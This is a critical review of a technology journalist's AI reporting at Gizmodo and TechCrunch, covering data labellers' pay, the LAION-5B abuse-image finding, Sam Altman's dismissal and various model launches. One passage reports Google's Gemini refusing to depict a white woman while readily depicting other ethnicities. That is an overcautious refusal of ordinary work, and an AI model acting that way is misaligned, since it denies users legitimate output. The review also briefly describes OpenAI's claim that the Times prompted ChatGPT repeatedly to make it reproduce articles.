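Ropek put much more work into covering what AI was already doing to people than into the risk of extinction. His two pieces on extinction contain no interviews or documents of his own and very little argument, while Gizmodo estimates that the BuzzFeed essay takes about 11 minutes to read. His AI Act article, which draws on interviews, was about police surveillance. An article in Scientific American argues that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography are the real threat from AI, and that "end-of-days hype" surrounds many of the firms that sell it. Ropek came close to this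 position when he asked why regulators who cared about AI safety had not started with the police, but he did not argue in any of these articles that fear of extinction distracts people from present harm. The imbalance is probably due in part to his job, since news reporters need events to report.

One such story was about the people who train chatbots. Project Humanities' *ChatGPT Is Powered by Human Contractors Getting Paid $15 Per Hour* (2023) lists it under 8 May 2023, and UCLA Faculty Association's *And then there is this* (2023) reprints long excerpts. NBC News had found that OpenAI was paying American contractors $15 an hour for data labelling, which means marking or rating examples for an AI system to learn from. One contractor, Alexej Savreux, told NBC that without labellers there would be no ChatGPT. Ropek added that OpenAI had earlier used workers in Kenya, some for as little as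 $2 an hour, to help build a filter for offensive material, which required them to read descriptions of murder, torture and incest. He blamed low local wages and weak labour laws for letting the company "get away with" such pay.

The article aggregates other reporting and focuses entirely on pay. TechSpot, working from the same facts, put the number of contractors at more than a thousand and noted that they got no benefits. The work has since become more specialised. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* describes a project called Stagecraft that has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers to teach ChatGPT about occupations from farming to commercial flying. Handshake AI, which supplies the freelancers, says expert labellers can earn up to $500 an hour, but it does not explicitly tie the listings with that rate to OpenAI.

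A separate Gizmodo article, *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images*, covered the abuse images mentioned in the December roundup. The dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of links to billions of images on the web, with descriptions, and developers had used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Researchers at Stanford's Internet Observatory checked it with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for recognising prohibited images, and found 3,226 suspected cases, many of which outside organisations confirmed. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the list, took it offline after seeing an advance copy of the report. Ropek asked Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, for comment but had received no reply by publication.

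Ropek carefully distinguishes suspected images from confirmed ones and states that LAION-5B holds links rather than pictures, which the headline obscures. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* puts the number of confirmed images in the hundreds. In August 2024, researchers said they had deleted more than 2,000 links from the database, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The deletion did not change models that had already been trained using those links.

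In February 2024, Ropek seemed to reverse his position on universal basic income. In *Universal Basic Income Has Been Tried Over and Over Again*, a Gizmodo article whose headline continues "It Works Every Time", he wrote that a basic income "might just be a great idea" for the United States. He had called it stupid ten months earlier, but the two views are not quite opposites. In the earlier essay, he attacked basic income as a permanent substitute for jobs. In the later article, he set aside what he called the "dystopian future" imagined by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and considered the payments as ordinary welfare. He still had no answer to his own objection that Congress would never pass it.

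His other charge, that executives promote the idea as a PR dodge, is hard to prove. White (2025), in *From innovation to inequality*, allows for some cynicism about Silicon Valley's motives but points out that some of its fiercest critics also expect AI to transform the workforce. Altman also acted on the idea through his involvement in the group behind a three-year study that gave people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month. He has since moved on from basic income to a scheme for "collective ownership" of parts of AI, according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*.

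Ropek's claim that every pilot programme had made the recipients happier and healthier is too strong. *Basic Income in Australia*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes a review of 34 studies of unconditional cash payments in low- and middle-income countries, with more than a million participants. The reviewers found that the money may make no difference to how much people use health services, although it probably improves some things, such as whether they have enough to eat. Those countries are a poor guide to the United States, and not all the payments were universal, but the results on health are still mixed.

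## Coverage of AI companies at Gizmodo and TechCrunch

Ropek's coverage of AI companies at Gizmodo often focused on OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Summary lines on his author pages link most of these articles to him, but for the articles on image generators and investment, the lines match only in subject.

### OpenAI and Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 without a full explanation, and he was back in charge within days. Gizmodo's *New Report Accuses Sam Altman of Being a Terrible Boss*, published that December, draws on two newspapers' accounts of what had gone wrong. Two people with knowledge of the situation told the Washington Post that the board had received complaints of "psychologically abusive" behaviour by Altman, including pitting employees against each other. Board members also felt that he had lied to them while trying to get a fellow member,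 Helen Toner, removed. According to the Wall Street Journal, that quarrel began over an AI safety paper, co-written by Toner, that criticized OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT when it did. Altman allegedly accused her of harming the company and urged other board members to fire her.

The summary line reduces these complaints to a portrait of "a manipulative liar". That is stronger than the Post's account, which described what board members believed, and the article includes no response from Altman. Ropek's own wording is crude ("asshole-ish behavior"), though he added that such conduct is not unusual in a chief executive. He was careful to say that nobody outside really knew why the board had acted. He also cautioned against reading too much into the staff revolt in Altman's favour, because the dismissal had endangered a deal that would let long-serving employees sell their shares.

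Ropek's reading of the evidence is less convincing. He saw growing support for Altman's personality as a cause of the firing, and contrasted this with an older theory that the board thought Altman was commercialising the technology too fast. But the Journal's report supports both explanations, because the quarrel with Toner began with criticism of the timing of a product release.

In February 2024, Ropek covered OpenAI's claim in court that the New York Times had "paid someone to hack" its products. The newspaper was suing OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its journalism without paying, and its complaint included examples of the chatbot reproducing its articles. According to OpenAI's filing, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accuses the New York Times of ‘Hacking’ ChatGPT*, the alleged hacker needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and fed the chatbot portions of the articles it was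 supposed to reproduce.

Ropek suggested that the newspaper had hired a contractor to see whether ChatGPT would repeat its reporting, but told readers this was a guess. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, told Gizmodo that the paper had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. His statement was probably added later, since Quartz ran a version in which Ropek was still waiting to hear from both sides. The version with Crosby's statement misspells the name of his law firm, Susman Godfrey, as "Susan Godfrey".

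The summary line's complaint that OpenAI was straining the definition of hacking is fair, because anyone can type a misleading prompt into a public chatbot. Its complaint that the accusations were vague is less fair, because the filing described the method in some detail, though it did not name the person. The detail matters because if ChatGPT repeats an article only after someone has pasted in part of it, few readers will use it to avoid paying for a subscription. Ropek quoted the claim about pasting without discussing it and moved on to OpenAI's scraping of the web, though he mentioned that many similar lawsuits had floundered.

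Ropek gave his own opinions more space in August 2025. Gizmodo's *As Fears About AI Grow, Sam Altman Says Gen-Z Are the Luckiest*, which has his byline in the site's Australian edition, begins with a New York Times story about computer science graduates who had resorted to looking for work at the restaurant chain Chipotle. It then turns to a podcast on which Altman said that young people would adapt to AI and that he worried more about 62-year-olds who don't want to retrain.

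Ropek credited Fortune with spotting Altman's remarks but changed one of them. *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that if he were graduating now, "I would feel like the luckiest kid in all of history." Ropek made "kid" plural inside the quotation marks and presented the phrase as Altman's description of a whole generation. Fortune's headline makes much the same change. Gizmodo's summary line adds that graduates "should be thankful for AI, according to Altman", but Altman doesn't ask for gratitude in any of the remarks in the article.

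Ropek dismissed much of what Altman said as "PR fluff". He described AI as largely a language prediction algorithm "on par with auto-correct", denied that it is conscious, and quoted Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, who argued that language models do not understand anything. But Altman's claim that a child born today will never be smarter than AI is mainly about ability, and a system could outperform people at most mental work without being conscious. Ropek then wrote that AI is good at replacing junior staff at technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with his comparison, since auto-correct has not replaced programmers.

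Unemployment among recent graduates was 6.1% in computer science and 7.5% in computer engineering, against 3% in biology and art history. Ropek wrote that unemployment in the field seemed to have "skyrocketed this year", but the figures he quoted compare subjects at a single time, so they do not establish that unemployment had risen or that AI was replacing workers.

Two other summary lines on his Gizmodo author page, from around the same month, are also mocking. One sums up Altman's attitude after "recent embarrassments" as "Onward and upward!" In the other, Altman issues a challenge with "a little wager".

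### Image generators, liability and investment

Ropek ran his own tests when image generators from Google and Meta turned out to have trouble depicting race. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Vikings and America's founders as ethnically diverse and produced images of Black Nazis. Google apologised, switched the feature off and promised to bring it back within weeks. Right-wing commentators, whom Gizmodo (2024) called "cretins", accused Google of racism against white people.

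Ropek wrote that he would have loved to report that they were exaggerating, but his own tests had persuaded him that they were basically correct. His conclusion is more credible because it went against his sympathies. Gemini made a picture of a Japanese woman at once. When he asked for a white woman, it replied that it was hesitant to generate images based solely on race or ethnicity. When he asked for an "Irish family", it produced an ethnically diverse one, with a white man in the background. The two requests for a woman make a good test because they differ only in ethnicity. However, an image generator can respond differently to the same request, and Ropek did not say how often he repeated them.

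That April, Ropek tried Meta's image generator, Imagine, after Mia Sato of The Verge got it to show an Asian man with a white woman only once in dozens of attempts. According to Gizmodo, Ropek never got that pairing, but he easily got other mixed couples, including a white man with an Asian woman.

According to the headline, preserved in the OECD's *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024), the generator "will not" depict a mixed-race couple, but Sato got it to do so once. Gizmodo's summary line uses the more accurate phrase "has a hard time". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the case as an AI incident because the pictures could reinforce social biases.

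Ropek ended with several baffled questions about why these companies were so bad at race. He didn't interview anyone for either article who might have answered them. The two faults were nearly opposite, so they may not have had the same cause. Gemini added diversity that nobody had asked for, while Imagine failed to produce it when people asked.

An earlier article, Gizmodo's *Should Section 230 Protect AI Companies From Being Sued Out of Existence?*, is about who should be liable for what AI products produce. It appeared in December 2023, amid rumours that the Senate would fast-track a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for the content they host. Hawley's attempt to pass the bill failed on 13 December, according to his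 office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*.

The headline makes the bill sound like a threat to the industry's survival, but Hawley presented it as making AI companies liable "like any other company". Congress wrote Section 230 for sites that carry other people's words, and because chatbots compose their own, AI companies may never have had the immunity that the bill would have removed. Ropek accurately described Section 230's implications for AI as unclear.

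In spring 2024, Ropek reported in Gizmodo that global corporate investment in AI had fallen for the second year running in 2023, though that year was widely considered a peak of AI hype. He took the figure from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which also shows a second yearly fall in private investment. The finding fit an argument he had made four months earlier, that AI's powers were exaggerated. But the figure covers AI of every kind, and the hype was about generative AI, where investment rose steeply in 2023, so the fall isn't evidence that investors had lost faith in chatbots.

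### TechCrunch in July 2026

Only the headlines and short summaries indexed by Feedbagel are available for Ropek's July 2026 TechCrunch articles. They show what TechCrunch published under his name, but not whom he interviewed or how he argued.

The most opinionated entry, from about 15 July, is *Anthropic's newest ad is creeping people out*, about a commercial from the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The ad opens with a sharp piano note and what sound like recordings of people asking whether AI can be trusted, who will "hit the brakes" and what work will mean if AI takes almost all the jobs, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*.

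In a two-sentence summary, TechCrunch wrote that Anthropic has "consistently attempted to depict itself as the ethical foil" to its competitors. It called the ad a "marketing stunt" that uses criticism of AI to make the company "seem aware of the responsibility it carries", and said the ad "would appear to be more of the same".

All of this concerns how Anthropic presents itself. The summary contains no accusation that the company behaves worse than its rivals, and an advertisement could not settle that question. To test it, a reporter would have to compare what the companies do, such as how they test a model before release or which customers they refuse. A company can also be sincerely worried about AI and use that worry to sell its product. But the suspicion is reasonable, because asking in a commercial who will hit the brakes does not commit Anthropic to slowing down.

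The "people" in the headline are harder to identify. TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* describes reactions to the ad as mixed, although its headline calls it "widely blasted". The critic it features is Altman, who runs a direct competitor and had reason to mock the ad. Fast Company Middle East argued, much as TechCrunch did, that Anthropic was casting itself as the good guy of AI and that the message clashed with public opinion.

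Ropek's article *Microsoft is reportedly training salespeople to talk down OpenAI and Anthropic* came out a day later. TechRadar's *Everyone else is selling parts* attributes the report to Bloomberg. At an internal meeting, executives coached salespeople to present Microsoft's models as cheaper and more efficient, and one called Claude slower and less accurate than Microsoft's Copilot. The Next Web's *Microsoft is coaching its salespeople to talk down the models* stresses the irony that Microsoft's products also run on models from companies it was disparaging.

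Ropek's summary mentions only efficiency and cost, but he had been following Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. About a week earlier, he reported that OpenAI said its new GPT-5.6 was the "preferred model" for Microsoft's workplace software, "amid breakup chatter".

The entries on new models are plainer. GPT-5.6 "promises improvements" in areas including cybersecurity. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, promises to be a cheaper alternative to other powerful models. The headline attributes the description "Opus-class" to Musk, a comparison with Anthropic's Opus models. Both summaries present these as the makers' claims and give no sign that anyone had tested them.

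Ropek put AI on a par with auto-correct less than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) opened with the more important news that OpenAI had staggered the release at the US government's request. The Trump administration was rethinking its hands-off approach because such models were becoming more powerful.

Meta launched its image generator Muse Image on 7 July with a feature that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a picture without notifying them. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) identifies the underlying dispute as whether companies should get consent first or leave people to opt out. Ropek's headline mentions that users were "already pushing back", but the summary lists advertising, decorating and "creator-based opportunities", which could have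 come from Meta's publicity.

Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July and admitted that it had "missed the mark", according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Ropek also covered the withdrawal and credited the news to Dylan Byers of Puck News.

### Differences between the two outlets

Gizmodo's summary lines are much ruder than TechCrunch's, though it would be unfair to compare whole Gizmodo articles with TechCrunch summaries. In early 2024, a Gizmodo summary line about Tesla's dispute with Nordic unions called Musk "the petulant billionaire". TechCrunch's summary for Grok 4.5 calls SpaceXAI "Elon Musk's tech company" and repeats the company's sales pitch without comment. Another Gizmodo line, from late 2023, describes chatbots in business software as "worthless", while TechCrunch's summary for Muse Spark 1.1, a coding model,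 describes the business uses Meta expects.

Much of this difference is probably house style. Gizmodo offers commentary with its news, whereas many of TechCrunch's readers build or invest in these products and want to know what a model costs and which companies are falling out. The products had also improved, so a reporter had less reason to call them worthless. The Anthropic summary shows that TechCrunch also allows opinion, though in more polite language.

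Ropek has covered OpenAI, Meta and Musk's companies at both outlets, though his tone has differed more than his subjects. At Gizmodo, he often wrote about these companies when something had gone wrong. Many of the TechCrunch entries are about launches, including a $230 light-up keyboard for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These entries are a small sample, however, covering a little over a week in a busy month for releases.

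Ropek relied on other outlets' scoops in both jobs, including those from the Post and the Journal at Gizmodo and from Bloomberg and Puck at TechCrunch. At Gizmodo he also ran his own tests and asked the companies questions. OpenAI, which he contacted for two of these articles, and Meta had not replied by publication. The TechCrunch summaries are too short to show whether he still does this kind of reporting.
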